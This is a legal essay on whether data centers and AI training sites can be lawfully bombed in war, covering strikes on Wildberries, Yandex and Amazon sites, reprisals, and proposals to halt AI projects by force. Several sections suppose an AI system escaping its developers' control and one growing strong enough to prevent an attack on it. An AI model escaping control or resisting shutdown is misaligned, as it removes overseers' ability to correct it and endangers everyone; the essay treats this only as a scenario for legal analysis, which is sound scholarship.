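Meduza found that soldiers received useful equipment through Wildberries, but did not establish which warehouses handled it or that destroying any one of them would noticeably affect military supplies. Davit Khachatryan, an international law researcher, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026) that Ukraine was treating the whole company as the target. In his view, Ukraine had alleged only that a marketplace listed goods with military uses, and never that the Russian state obtained supplies through these buildings. This is a little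 unfair to Zelensky, whose first statement did concern the warehouses' activities, although Meduza could not verify it from open sources.

Khachatryan accepts that solid evidence about some warehouses can support an inference about another. But Wildberries has roughly 200 large facilities, so the evidence would have to be extensive, and current at the time of each attack. An attacker would face the same problem with a cloud company, and would probably find it harder to solve. A tenant's work can move to another data center without leaving a trace visible to outsiders, whereas a parcel has an address and must pass through particular buildings.

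### The Gulf sites

Iran's argument for striking the Amazon sites was also more about the company than the buildings. Amazon is one of four suppliers, along with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, under the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. Klonowska and Schmitt add that American forces reportedly continued to use Anthropic's Claude during the campaign against Iran, presumably through Amazon data centers. But neither fact shows that any military work was done in the UAE or Bahrain.

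American rules make it unlikely that the sites stored much US military data. Cloud contractors must keep such data in the United States, unless it is on Defense Department premises or the appropriate official has authorized another location. The Gulf sites were not on American bases, so storing the data there would have required authorization. Klonowska and Schmitt do not know whether anyone gave it, and they doubt that officials would have for classified data.

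They think that if the sites did any military work, it was more likely helping to run military AI, because urgent work benefits from nearby computers. Iran was in armed conflict with Israel, the UAE and Bahrain as well as the United States, and work for any of these countries' armed forces could have made the sites military objectives.

No public evidence shows that any of these forces used the sites. Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude only that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to acquire one. Their caution is sensible because whether the strikes were lawful depends partly on what Iran knew at the time, and Iran may have had secret intelligence about the sites.

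Iran's reported explanation weakens that defense. If the Guards struck the data centers to find out what role they played, they attacked before establishing any military use. On the public record, the presumption of civilian status applies and the strikes in the UAE were unlawful.

Even less information is available about Tehran, where Moffet and Travers say American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers on March 5. They think too little is known to decide whether those strikes were war crimes.

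## Can an AI training site be attacked for what it may produce?

A site that is still training an AI model may have no military user. A state that wants to destroy it is worried about what the finished model will do. Under Article 52(2), an object can be a military objective because of its "purpose", meaning its intended future use. For example, an attacker with good evidence that the enemy's navy will move into a civilian port next week need not wait until it does. Lawyers disagree about what counts as evidence of such an intention.

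### Two readings of "purpose"

Alcala and Nasu defend a broad reading in their Lieber Institute article, arguing that states have long treated some outwardly civilian infrastructure, such as oil refineries, as a legitimate target because of its design or latent military potential. A data center may therefore qualify as a target before any armed force has used it. They accept that either a contract or ownership of the computers may indicate intended military use. They also include privately owned computers whose capabilities could serve a military interest, such as those fast enough to run battlefield simulations in real time.

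They cite as an example El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that runs simulations for the program that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. This doesn't help their argument much, because El Capitan belongs to the government and already does weapons work, so it would probably qualify as a target by its present use. The example does not show that speed alone can make a private computer a target.

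*The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), a report by an International Law Association study group, sets a stricter test. The group reasoned that if a mere possibility of military use were enough, "almost no limits in target selection would exist". It requires clear indications that the enemy will use the object for military action, based on objective information about that specific object, not a class of objects. The attacker doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a reasonable commander must be able to conclude that the object will contribute to the enemy's military action. A worst-case guess is not enough, but an enemy decision to use the object can be, even before it is carried out.

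The group gives an example from the Falklands War of 1982, when an official order allowed the British government to requisition merchant ships for the war. Ships that carried troops to the islands were plainly military objectives. But if the order gave only a general power to requisition, no ship was a target in advance unless an attacker could determine that the government would take it.

Schmitt takes the same position in Just Security, where he rejects "mere capacity for conversion to military use" as a basis for attack.

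Both readings would probably allow an attack if the enemy's army had signed a contract to take over a particular building next month. They disagree about capability, where the strict reading seems better. Alcala and Nasu also apply their approach to 3D printers, including printers in a garage workshop that could switch to making drone parts once someone loads a different file. They rely on the requirement of a definite military advantage to limit the number of targets, and they warn against presuming that such objects are targetable. The advantage requirement works as a limit for printers, since destroying one of thousands achieves little, but it is much weaker for the largest AI clusters, which an army could not easily replace.

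### What a cluster's size proves

The chips that train a commercial chatbot can also train software that recognizes tanks in drone footage. On the broad reading, a very large cluster might be a military objective because of its computing power and the shortage of substitutes, especially if the state owned it. On the strict reading, computing power is not enough to make the cluster a target, because it shows only what the enemy could do. A law that let the government commandeer private computing in wartime would not change this, just as Britain's general power over merchant ships did not make each ship a target.

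The readings could lead to different conclusions about Yandex's three supercomputers. They were among the most powerful in Russia, which might be enough to make them military objectives under Alcala and Nasu's reading. Schmitt and the study group would want evidence that the Russian armed forces were using them or had decided to, and Ukraine has published none.

Strategists often think about computing power more broadly than lawyers do. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) measures a nation's power in AI partly by its total computing capacity. In its model, a rival can hold the nation back by interfering with its chips, electricity or water, including through physical attacks like Iran's. Governments may reason this way, but this reasoning does not meet the legal test. Schmitt includes logistics in "military action", but a contribution to the country's general economic or political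 strength is not enough.

### Proposals to stop AI projects by force

In March 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if it is built with anything like present methods. He wrote that governments should enforce the halt even against countries that had not agreed to it, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He later said that he did not mean a nuclear first strike.

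Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty along similar lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, countries could disrupt the project by "other means at their disposal", a phrase broad enough to include bombing.

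In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focus more on rivalry between states. They expect any state that seeks AI dominance to face sabotage by its rivals, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The rivals' possible responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to physical attacks on data centers. They deny advocating such attacks. They recommend building large AI data centers far from cities, which they call "city avoidance", and sparing data centers that run consumer AI services from attack.

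In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of AI deterrence and restate the prediction that capable states would threaten to sabotage AI projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival.

These proposals classify data centers by how dangerous their work is, but their legal status depends on their military role. A remote site where a private company is training a superintelligent model would be an obvious target under MAIM, but it might well be a civilian object. A site used both to answer consumers' questions and to pick targets for an army would be a military objective, even though it might not be a target under MAIM. Building far from cities reduces the number of people a strike would hurt, but it does not make a strike on a civilian site lawful.

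Espionage and cyber sabotage raise fewer problems under humanitarian law than physical strikes. The study group does not regard breaking into a network or copying its data as an attack, so a state can do either without showing that the developer's computers are a military objective. Corrupting a training run to make the model useless is a harder case, because governments disagree about whether an attack requires physical damage.

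### A model built for the armed forces

No court has applied Article 52(2) to an AI training run, so the conclusions in this case and the next two are inferences from the general rules.

The easiest case is a site where a country at war is training a model to steer its attack drones. The site already serves the armed forces, even though the model has not yet been deployed. It therefore probably qualifies as a military objective by its present use, and the attacker may not need to rely on its purpose. The closest comparison is an armaments factory, which is a military objective even before the weapons leave it.

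The attacker must still show a definite military advantage. Developers regularly save copies, called checkpoints, of a partly trained model. If they store these elsewhere and have enough spare chips, destroying the site may delay them by only a few days. If chips are scarce, the delay could last for months.

How close the model is to use also matters. The advantage need not be immediate, so a model that will reach the troops in a few months can be worth destroying now if the war is likely to continue. But any advantage from destroying an exploratory project that might lead to a weapon in ten years would probably be too uncertain.

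### A commercial model that the state is likely to adopt

Armies often adapt technology that others developed for civilians. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) finds that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in AI. The military systems it lists include Defense Llama, from Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from China's People's Liberation Army. Both adapt versions of Llama, a general-purpose model that the American company Meta trained and released to the public.

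A correct prediction that armies will adopt a model does not show what the owner of the training site intends. Anybody could download Meta's Llama, and the armies that adopted it included China's, which Meta had no plan to arm. If likely adoption were enough to justify an attack, an enemy of China could have claimed a reason to bomb an American company's training site.

On the strict reading, the attacker needs evidence of a decision, such as an army's order for this model or a date for its delivery. A general agreement to buy whatever the company sells is too vague. On the broad reading, such an agreement might be enough, and perhaps the model's capabilities alone would be.

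Timing further limits this argument. If the army will run the finished model on its own computers, the training site contributes to military action only by producing the model. The site becomes a target at the earliest when the attacker has reliable evidence that the army will take the model. It stops being a target when training ends and the files have been transferred, unless it will be used for further military work. Even during that period, the attacker may gain little if the army could buy a similar model from another company.

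A government that feared a training run might also look for a small military tenant at the site and cite that tenant as its reason for bombing the building. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* notes that attacks with more than one purpose have received comparatively little attention, although the law on them affects both states and individual commanders. If the tenant's work makes the building a military objective, the extra motive probably does not make the strike unlawful. But the attacker could weigh only the gain from stopping the military work against the harm to civilians, and that gain might be small.

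### A civilian model that might escape control

In the last case, a private company is training a model for civilian customers, and its government has no military plans for the model. Another state concludes that the finished system would probably escape its developers' control and might kill everyone, including the developers.

The site seems to fail both parts of the test for a military objective. Purpose means a use that the enemy intends, and nobody intends to lose control of an AI system. An escaped system would not contribute to the enemy's military action, because it would threaten the enemy's soldiers as much as anyone else's. Preventing a catastrophe, however valuable, would not give the attacker an advantage over an opposing armed force.

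Article 52(2) has no exception for extreme risks, so the size of the danger makes no difference. A civilian laboratory that stored a deadly virus insecurely would also be a civilian object, even if a leak could kill millions of people in the attacking state.

The attacker might plead necessity, a general defense for states that break a rule to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codified the defense, considered it unavailable for breaches of humanitarian rules meant to apply when a state is in peril. The International Court of Justice was less definite in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake. But the court was considering a type of weapon, and it did not say that a threatened state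 may attack civilian objects.

Someone who is sure that the model would kill billions of people may still think the strike is right, but on this analysis they would be defending a violation of humanitarian law.

### A weapon in development?

Supporters of a strike could reply that a superintelligent system is a weapon in development, whatever its makers intend. It could break into military networks, design new weapons and plan campaigns, and a government at war would be unlikely to limit it to civilian work. If the attacker waited for proof of military use, the system might by then be strong enough to prevent an attack.

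States have attacked unfinished weapons programs before. In 1943 Norwegian commandos and later American bombers struck the Vemork plant in occupied Norway, which made hydrogen for fertilizer but also supplied heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The raids took place decades before Additional Protocol I, but they suggest that a largely civilian plant can matter militarily long before a weapon exists. At Vemork, though, the attackers could identify a product that was going to an enemy government's program.

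The reply works if similar evidence shows that a state means to use the AI system against its enemies, because the project is then no longer purely civilian. Without such evidence, the argument depends on what the system could do, which is not enough on the strict reading. The fear of losing control of the system also weakens the argument. A weapon is something one side uses against the other, and a system that nobody can control is hard to describe as either side's weapon.

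Alcala and Nasu's reading is more favorable to the attacker, because a superintelligent system would have exceptional military potential. But their examples of capability are computers that would help an army do its own work, so applying their reading to a system that might attack everyone is a further inference.

### The comparison with Iran's nuclear sites

Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iran had no nuclear weapon, so they attacked largely because of what the sites might produce. Much of the legal debate concerned jus ad bellum, especially whether Iran posed a threat imminent enough to justify self-defense. Whether the sites were lawful targets is a separate question, much closer to whether an AI training site can be attacked for what it may produce.

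Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above what ordinary power stations need and a short technical step from weapons grade. It had also secretly built Fordow inside a mountain. But the US director of national intelligence told Congress in March 2025 that American agencies judged Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel said it had intelligence of work on one. On the strict reading, the enrichment plants' status by purpose depends heavily on the quality of Israel's evidence. On the broad reading, the capacity to make weapons material might be enough.

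Schmitt points out in Just Security that the Protocol's special protection for nuclear power stations does not cover enrichment or research facilities. The ordinary test therefore applies to an enrichment plant, as it does to an AI cluster.

The case for attacking an AI cluster would usually be weaker. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has few civilian uses, and inspectors can measure it. But a huge training run is a normal way to make a commercial product, and inspectors cannot tell from the number of chips who will use the model.

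No court has ruled on whether the Iranian sites were military objectives. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 does not settle the question either, because the Security Council condemned that raid as a violation of the UN Charter, which is a matter of jus ad bellum.

### "Military action" before a war begins

A strike on a training site might be the first act of a war. If a single strike is enough to start an armed conflict, as the ICRC holds, the strike must satisfy Article 52(2). That article requires the site to contribute to "military action", but no fighting has started yet.

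The words must cover what the enemy's forces are preparing to do in the conflict that the attack begins, as well as fighting already under way. Otherwise, a state could never lawfully hit an enemy airfield in the opening minutes of a war. This reading is an inference, but it fits Schmitt's broad description of military action.

For a training site, however, the attacker has to predict that the developers will finish the model, that the armed forces will use it, and that the war will last long enough for this to matter. If the attacker plans one raid and expects peace afterward, it is hard to say which enemy operation the raid would weaken. Arguing that the raid weakens the enemy for some later war conflicts with the study group's view that an object's status depends on present circumstances, and not on those at "some hypothetical future time".

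A state that claims self-defense faces another condition, which Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, discusses in the Lieber Institute's *Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Targeting* (2026). In a limited exchange of force, the target must be connected to the attack that the state is trying to stop. This condition almost disappears in a full-scale invasion. In both situations, the target must still meet the test in humanitarian law.

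### Does a treaty or UN mandate change the site's status?

A country that broke a treaty on AI training would be acting illegally, but the training would not necessarily be military. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's publicly released model, took about four times the number of calculations that their draft treaty would allow. A company could therefore exceed the limit by building a better chatbot.

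A treaty could still help an attacker obtain evidence. Under the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours after the coalition's governing council called for an inspection. If the inspectors found an army's delivery schedule, it could help show intended military use. A refusal would be suspicious, but the company might only be hiding a commercial project that broke the rules.

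Governments might try to agree in advance, by treaty, that any illegal training site counts as a military objective. No authority has decided whether they could. It seems doubtful, because the ban on attacking civilian objects protects civilians, and their government's signature should not remove that protection. The clause also would not bind countries that stayed outside the treaty, and the draft treaty's measures against the spread of AI chips are aimed mainly at those countries.

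A Security Council mandate can make the use of force lawful under the UN Charter, but it does not ordinarily change which targets may be attacked. Kolb says that the targeting rules of humanitarian law can "never be cast away". If the Council had merely authorized "all necessary measures", its usual formula for permitting force, a government would have a weak argument for overriding those rules on the ground that Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. NATO had such a mandate in Libya in 2011 and still accepted that the targeting rules applied.

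The legal effect of an express Council order to destroy a named civilian data center is less certain, because no authority has ruled on such an order. The Council could avoid the problem by ordering the host country to shut the site down, or by authorizing troops to take it over. If the troops met no resistance and only switched off the machines, they would probably not be carrying out an "attack", because they would have used no violence. They would still need a legal basis for seizing the property, but they would not have to show that the data center was a military objective.

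## Can economic damage, pressure or retaliation justify a strike?

A government that cannot or will not show that enemy forces use a data center may try to justify attacking it by citing the money its owner earns for the enemy state, the pressure an outage puts on the enemy's public, or an earlier attack on its own side. Most states do not accept that any of these makes a civilian data center a lawful target. However, the United States accepts the argument about money in some cases, and the rules on retaliation differ from state to state.

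### The American view of war-sustaining objects

Under the US Law of War Manual, objects that contribute effectively to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" are military objectives. Schmitt explains in Just Security that these include infrastructure whose output, typically oil for export, pays for the war. Khachatryan, writing for the Lieber Institute, adds that the Manual's examples include power stations and facilities that refine and distribute oil.

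The textual argument is that Article 52(2) requires an effective contribution to "military action" but does not expressly require that the contribution help a particular operation. The Manual infers from this that an object can qualify without any immediate tactical or operational gain. If "military action" means the war effort as a whole, money that buys ammunition contributes to it much as a munitions factory does.

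This view is most persuasive when one product pays for much of a war. During the American Civil War, the Confederacy had little industry and bought many of its weapons abroad with money from cotton, so Union forces destroyed cotton. In 2015 the United States stepped up air attacks on the oil trade of the Islamic State group, which used the income to pay its fighters. In both cases, the attacker could trace the money to the fighting, and the enemy had few other ways to raise it. Burning cotton may also kill fewer people than fighting the troops it pays for.

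Most states and commentators reject the American view, as does Schmitt. He considers the link between government revenue and military action too weak, because almost any productive business could be said to sustain a war. An ICRC commentary likewise excludes contributions that merely sustain the economy behind the fighting. Schmitt also doubts that such attacks offer a *definite* military advantage, because their effect on the army depends on markets, national budgets and later purchasing decisions.

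The American view matters only when money is the sole connection between an object and the fighting. A refinery that supplies fuel to the army is a military objective because of its use, so an attacker does not need to rely on its revenue.

### A cloud company's revenue and taxes

For an ordinary cloud company, that connection has several steps. Customers pay the company, the company pays taxes, the government divides the money among many purposes, and the defense ministry buys weapons with some of it.

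Suppose a company's taxes provide 1 percent of a government's revenue, and an attacker destroys one of its six data centers. Even if the company's taxes fall by a sixth, the government loses less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. It could borrow that amount or spend less on roads, so military spending might not change. On the majority view, the site makes no effective contribution to military action. On the American view, the attacker would still struggle to show the "concrete and perceptible" advantage that the Manual requires.

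A state that earned most of its foreign currency by renting compute to foreign AI companies, and bought missiles with the proceeds, would be more like the Confederacy. The United States might regard that state's data centers as war-sustaining objects, but most other states would not.

The data center in Balakovo that serves Sberbank falls somewhere in between. The Russian state owns a majority of the bank, so it receives dividends as well as taxes. But an attack on the bank's computers mainly interrupts customers' payments, and the effect on dividends is hard to predict.

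A broad version of the American argument would also expose American companies to attack. Amazon pays taxes to a government that was at war with Iran. If paying those taxes were enough to make a company's property a military target, Iran could lawfully have attacked any profitable Amazon data center, regardless of who was using it.

### Sanctions by drone

Ukraine's attacks on Wildberries warehouses illustrate the economic argument for strikes. Poland described the retailer as Russia's largest taxpayer when it sanctioned the company in 2022. In July 2026 the European Union sanctioned Wildberries' banking arm for contributing to the Russian budget. Zelensky called Ukraine's air campaign "long-range sanctions", and Ukrainian analysts close to the effort presented destroying the warehouses as a blow to the budget that pays for Russia's war.

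Khachatryan objects that sanctions apply to companies, whereas the law of targeting applies to individual objects. He writes that Ukraine has "enacted" the American interpretation without arguing for it. He points out that lists of sanctioned companies are public and already explain why each company matters to the enemy's economy. Other governments could easily turn them into target lists.

The economic effects are also hard to direct. Analysts cited by the Russian edition of *Forbes* estimated that merchants who sold goods through Wildberries lost 215 to 280 billion rubles. The company says it owes them nothing because it had revised its contract a few weeks earlier to exclude liability for drone damage. Much of the immediate loss therefore fell on independent merchants, and no one knows how much less the Russian army could spend as a result.

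Ukraine has a better argument when it points to shortages at the front. The Kyiv Independent's *Is Wildberries a legitimate military target?* quotes the Ukrainian drone commander Yurii Fedorenko as saying that Russian forces had begun to ration drone cameras, propellers and batteries after the attacks. If the attacks caused the shortage, they brought an ordinary military advantage, although Ukraine would still need evidence about each warehouse. For a data center, Ukraine would need evidence that Russian units lost software they needed when that site failed.

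### Pressure to end the war

An attacker may hope that people who cannot bank, work or call a taxi will demand peace. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, its air commander said he had wanted to cut off electricity and water and destroy major bridges in Belgrade on the first night, so that the city's "leading citizens" would ask themselves and President Slobodan Milošević why they were at war. According to an article on the Kerch Strait bridge in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, the fierce criticism of this remark was correct "as a matter of law".

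Schmitt does not count political, economic, financial or psychological gains as military advantage, nor does he count general pressure on the enemy to give up. The idea is much older than the Protocol. In the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, governments agreed that the only legitimate aim in war was to weaken the enemy's military forces.

If pressure on civilians counted as a military advantage, an attack would become easier to justify as more civilians depended on the target. A data center that ran a country's banks and hospitals could be a better target than one that ran the logistics of an army brigade. The proportionality rule would also make little sense, because attackers could count civilian hardship toward the same military advantage that they must weigh against civilian harm.

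The strongest counterargument is that a shorter war may save lives. An international claims commission gave this argument some support when it ruled on Ethiopia's bombing of an Eritrean power station. It described effective pressure to end a war as an evident military advantage. Schmitt answers that this reasoning removes the word "military" from the test. A government may make peace because its army has run out of fuel or lost its communications, but in that case the attack first weakened the army.

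O'Brien (2026), a scholar of military strategy, predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that governments will come to see data centers as effective and legitimate strategic targets. He may be right about what governments will do, but an attack can be very effective at disrupting a country without bringing a definite military advantage.

An attacker may welcome the pressure that a lawful strike creates. For example, if a data center is a military objective because the enemy uses it to select targets for its artillery, the attacker may be pleased that its loss also embarrasses the enemy government. But the attacker cannot count that embarrassment when deciding whether the site is a military objective or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

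### Attacks and threats meant to spread terror

Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I separately prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The ICRC's study treats this ban as customary law, which would bind Iran, Israel and the United States too. In the Galić case, the appeals judges held that prosecutors must prove intent to spread terror, but not that civilians were actually terrorized.

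Most data center outages probably do not meet this definition. Losing access to photos or a taxi app is annoying, and losing access to money can be frightening, but terror is more extreme. The ban would be more relevant if an attacker repeatedly bombed occupied buildings so that people were afraid to go to work.

Threats against technology companies are harder to assess. On March 31, 2026, Iranian state media named Apple, Meta, Intel and other American companies as targets, according to Georgia Tech. If Iran mainly wanted the companies to stop helping its enemies, the threat was coercive, but its primary purpose may not have been to spread terror. Carrying it out against civilian buildings would still have been unlawful.

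### What a reprisal requires

In international humanitarian law, a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop violating that law, rather than to take revenge. If an attack on a military objective complies with the other targeting rules, it does not need to be justified as a reprisal, even if the attacker is also retaliating.

Suppose one state has unlawfully bombed a civilian data center in another, and the second state wants to respond by bombing a civilian data center in the first. If no treaty stops it, customary law still imposes several conditions. Schmitt lists most of them:

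- **Prior demand:** The victim state must first demand that its enemy stop the violations.
- **Last resort:** It must have exhausted other means of making the enemy comply, such as diplomatic pressure.
- **Warning:** It must warn the enemy that reprisals will follow and give it an opportunity to comply.
- **Proportion:** The response must be proportionate to the original violation, which is a different test from the proportionality rule for attacks.
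- **High-level authority:** Only very senior officials can authorize a reprisal. The commander of a drone unit cannot.
- **The right parties:** Only the state that suffered the violation may respond, and only against the state responsible.

The ICRC's study adds that a reprisal must end once the enemy complies with the law. These conditions are meant to prevent the usual course of retaliation, in which each side treats the other's latest attack as permission for its own.

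### Who may still use reprisals?

Russia and Ukraine cannot rely on these conditions to justify reprisals against civilian objects, because both have joined Additional Protocol I, under which civilian objects "shall not be the object of attack or of reprisals" (Article 52(1)). If Russia unlawfully destroys a Ukrainian data center, Ukraine may attack military objectives in Russia, but it may not destroy a civilian data center in return.

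When Britain joined Additional Protocol I in 1998, it reserved the right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures that the Protocol would otherwise forbid. It said it would do so only after the enemy ignored a formal warning, and only with approval from the highest level of government. Russia and Ukraine made no such reservation.

The law is less clear for states outside the Protocol. The United States disputes that customary law bans reprisals against civilian objects, and Schmitt notes that the ICRC has not claimed that customary law bans all such reprisals. The United States, Israel and Iran can therefore argue that such a reprisal could be lawful in principle. They would still have to meet all the conditions for a reprisal, and Schmitt says that the tit-for-tat attacks between Iran and its enemies have not met them.

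He gives the example of Iran's attacks on desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets about 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination. Even if the United States had violated humanitarian law, Iran could not lawfully take reprisals against Kuwait.

### The American threat of July 2026

In July 2026 President Donald Trump threatened that each time Iran shot at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz, the United States would destroy "ONE BRIDGE OR POWER PLANT" in Iran. Schmitt considers this an apparent threat of reprisal. He concludes that carrying it out would be unlawful unless the bridge or power plant was already a military objective, because the United States was not the victim of Iran's unlawful attacks on shipping and had not met all the other conditions for a reprisal.

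Trump's statement came from a high enough level of government and could perhaps serve as a demand and a warning. But it applied to "any" attack on a ship, whether or not the ship was American. An unlawful attack on an American ship might make the United States a victim, but its response would still have to be a proportionate last resort. Trump promised to destroy a bridge or power plant even if Iran's missile missed.

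The same analysis would apply to a data center as to a bridge or power plant. A fixed penalty for each attack also conflicts with the duty to assess each target individually. Some Iranian bridges probably carry military supplies and may be lawful targets, but Iran's attack on a ship does not show which ones.

### Iran's stated reasons

Iran claims that the Amazon sites supported enemy forces. If they did, that military use could justify an attack without any argument about retaliation. Iran has also given broader reasons. According to SMEX, a digital rights organization, the Tasnim news agency argued in March that Iran's range of legitimate targets was growing as the conflict became an "infrastructure war". Tasnim also threatened American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military.

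Tasnim's argument is legally wrong. Attacks on one side's infrastructure do not make the other side's infrastructure a military objective. A Google site that processed Israeli intelligence might qualify as one, but a site's inclusion on a list of around 30 does not prove that it was used this way.

The Intercept describes the strikes on Amazon as retaliation for the American and Israeli war against Iran. Starting a war may violate jus ad bellum, but a reprisal under humanitarian law must respond to a violation of humanitarian law.

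The first strikes on Amazon also could not have been a response to the reported attacks on data centers in Tehran, which came later. Moffet and Travers date the first of those attacks to March 5, and Georgia Tech cites a report that a missile hit another data center there, belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, on March 11.

On the public record, Iran's strikes do not qualify as lawful reprisals. Iran might have been responding to other alleged violations, but it would still need to explain why it attacked buildings in the UAE. Amazon's American ownership helps Iran's case only slightly, because the buildings were outside the United States and their known users included Emirati banks.

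### Russia's and Ukraine's stated reasons

Russia's joke that its attacks were a "forced digital detox" suggests, if anything, that it wanted to take Ukrainians offline, which is not a military advantage. Russia may still have had evidence that some of the data centers served Ukrainian forces, but it would need such evidence for each site it attacked.

Russia has also used retaliation as an argument before. President Vladimir Putin, quoted in an article on reprisals in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), defended attacks on Ukraine's power infrastructure by asking, "But who started it?" He mentioned the attack on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. That bridge carried supplies for Russian forces, so Ukraine may have been entitled to attack it, in which case there was no violation for Russia to respond to. Even if the attack was unlawful, the Protocol prohibited Russia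 from retaliating against civilian objects.

The same rule applies to Ukraine. *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, says that Kyiv described the Yandex strikes as retaliation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* also describes them that way. Zelensky said "We hit back," but retaliation cannot justify an attack on a civilian data center, however unlawful Russia's own attacks were.

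When he made that remark, Zelensky also spoke about Russian strikes that had killed 29 people in Pryluky and more than 30 in Kramatorsk. According to Meduza, he promised a response but said Ukraine would never target children. The ban on reprisals is meant for situations like this, in which a government understandably wants to retaliate, since a state that has suffered no violation has no reason to claim a right of reprisal.

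Retaliating in kind may not cause equal harm. DIESL explains that Ukraine moved critical government and banking work abroad in 2022, while Russian policy and Western sanctions concentrated Russia's critical work at home. An attack on a data center in Russia may therefore do more damage than an attack on a similar one in Ukraine. The Yandex outages affected even glucose monitors, and organizations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova appear to use the company's services.

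Ukraine might still have a lawful reason that it has not made public. If Russian forces were using the three Yandex sites, that use could make them military objectives despite the talk of retaliation. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions raised by both countries' attacks. Neither government's public statements show that the data centers it hit were lawful targets.

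## If only some servers serve the military, is the whole site a target?

A commercial data center may run an army's software on a few machines and the software of banks, schools and shops on the rest. Whether the site can be attacked depends on whether the military work meets the test in Article 52(2), however small its share of the total. The everyday label "dual-use" neither permits an attack on the site nor protects it from one.

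Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in the *Yale Law Journal* that decades of attacks on dual-use objects have blurred the line between military objectives and civilian objects, at great risk to civilians. They say the United States played a critical part in this. Most accounts of the practice begin with the 1991 Gulf War.

Defining "the object" is harder. Mark Lattimer, director of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, quotes a rule from the US Law of War Manual in his Lieber Institute article: "objects that contain military objectives are military objectives". Under that wording, a single army server could make the building around it a target. But the same reasoning would extend to the campus that contains the building, and then to the city, so there must be some limit.

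### From campus to server

The term "data center" can refer to one building or to a campus of several. In Just Security, Schmitt gives the example of a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel. Only those tanks can be military objectives. The others are civilian objects, so an attacker may not aim at them and must count any incidental damage to them when assessing proportionality. This is true even if a single word, such as "facility" or "center", covers the whole group.

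The same reasoning applies to a campus. If an army rents servers in Building 3, Building 4 is still a civilian object, even if the same company owns both. Schmitt explains in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, Lieber Institute, 2021) that a tunnel or covered walkway between them does not generally make them one object. Some cases are less clear, such as two server halls that share a wall and a roof, and no treaty defines a building.

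Schmitt also distinguishes military use of a building from the presence of soldiers in it. An officer who visits a data center to discuss a contract may be a lawful target, but the visit does not make the building one. Any damage to the building from an attack on the officer is incidental harm.

Lawyers disagree about whether to assess a data center as one object or several. Alcala and Nasu write for the Lieber Institute that a data center "is not a singular object". They would separately assess the buildings and their support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. Klonowska and Schmitt, in Just Security, treat the building and its servers as one military objective because the servers are probably attached to the building and networked.

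This difference may not matter much for the building, since Alcala and Nasu accept that military work on the servers can make the facility a target. But it could matter for the civilian servers, because if each server is a separate object, a bank's server is still civilian when the army's server in the next rack is a military objective. Alcala and Nasu do not say whether they would treat each server as a separate object.

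### The whole building or only the military part?

Most lawyers think that military use of part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt quote the International Law Association's study group, which called this "today's prevailing understanding". León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, also told The Intercept that this is the dominant view.

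Schmitt supports a minority view that if an attacker can identify the part of a building the enemy is using and strike it separately, only that part is a military objective. Otherwise, the whole building is. The treaty definition refers to "objects", and in his view nothing in it requires an attacker to treat physically connected spaces as one object.

Schmitt was responding to a debate about Israel's destruction of Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza in May 2021. The 12-story building contained apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said that Hamas occupied several floors and that its forces could not bring down only those floors. If both claims were true, the whole tower was a military objective on either view. If Israel could have struck those floors separately, attacking the entire tower would have been unlawful under Schmitt's view.

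Critics object that, under this approach, the same building could be one object for a poorly equipped army and several for a well-equipped one. Schmitt answers that other targeting rules already depend on what the attacker can do. For example, an attacker may not bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one large target, and whether it can strike them separately depends partly on its weapons.

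This answer is reasonable, but the majority view still has more support as a statement of current law. Schmitt knows of no state that has adopted his interpretation. The rule on precautions requires what is "feasible", but the definition of a military objective does not include that word.

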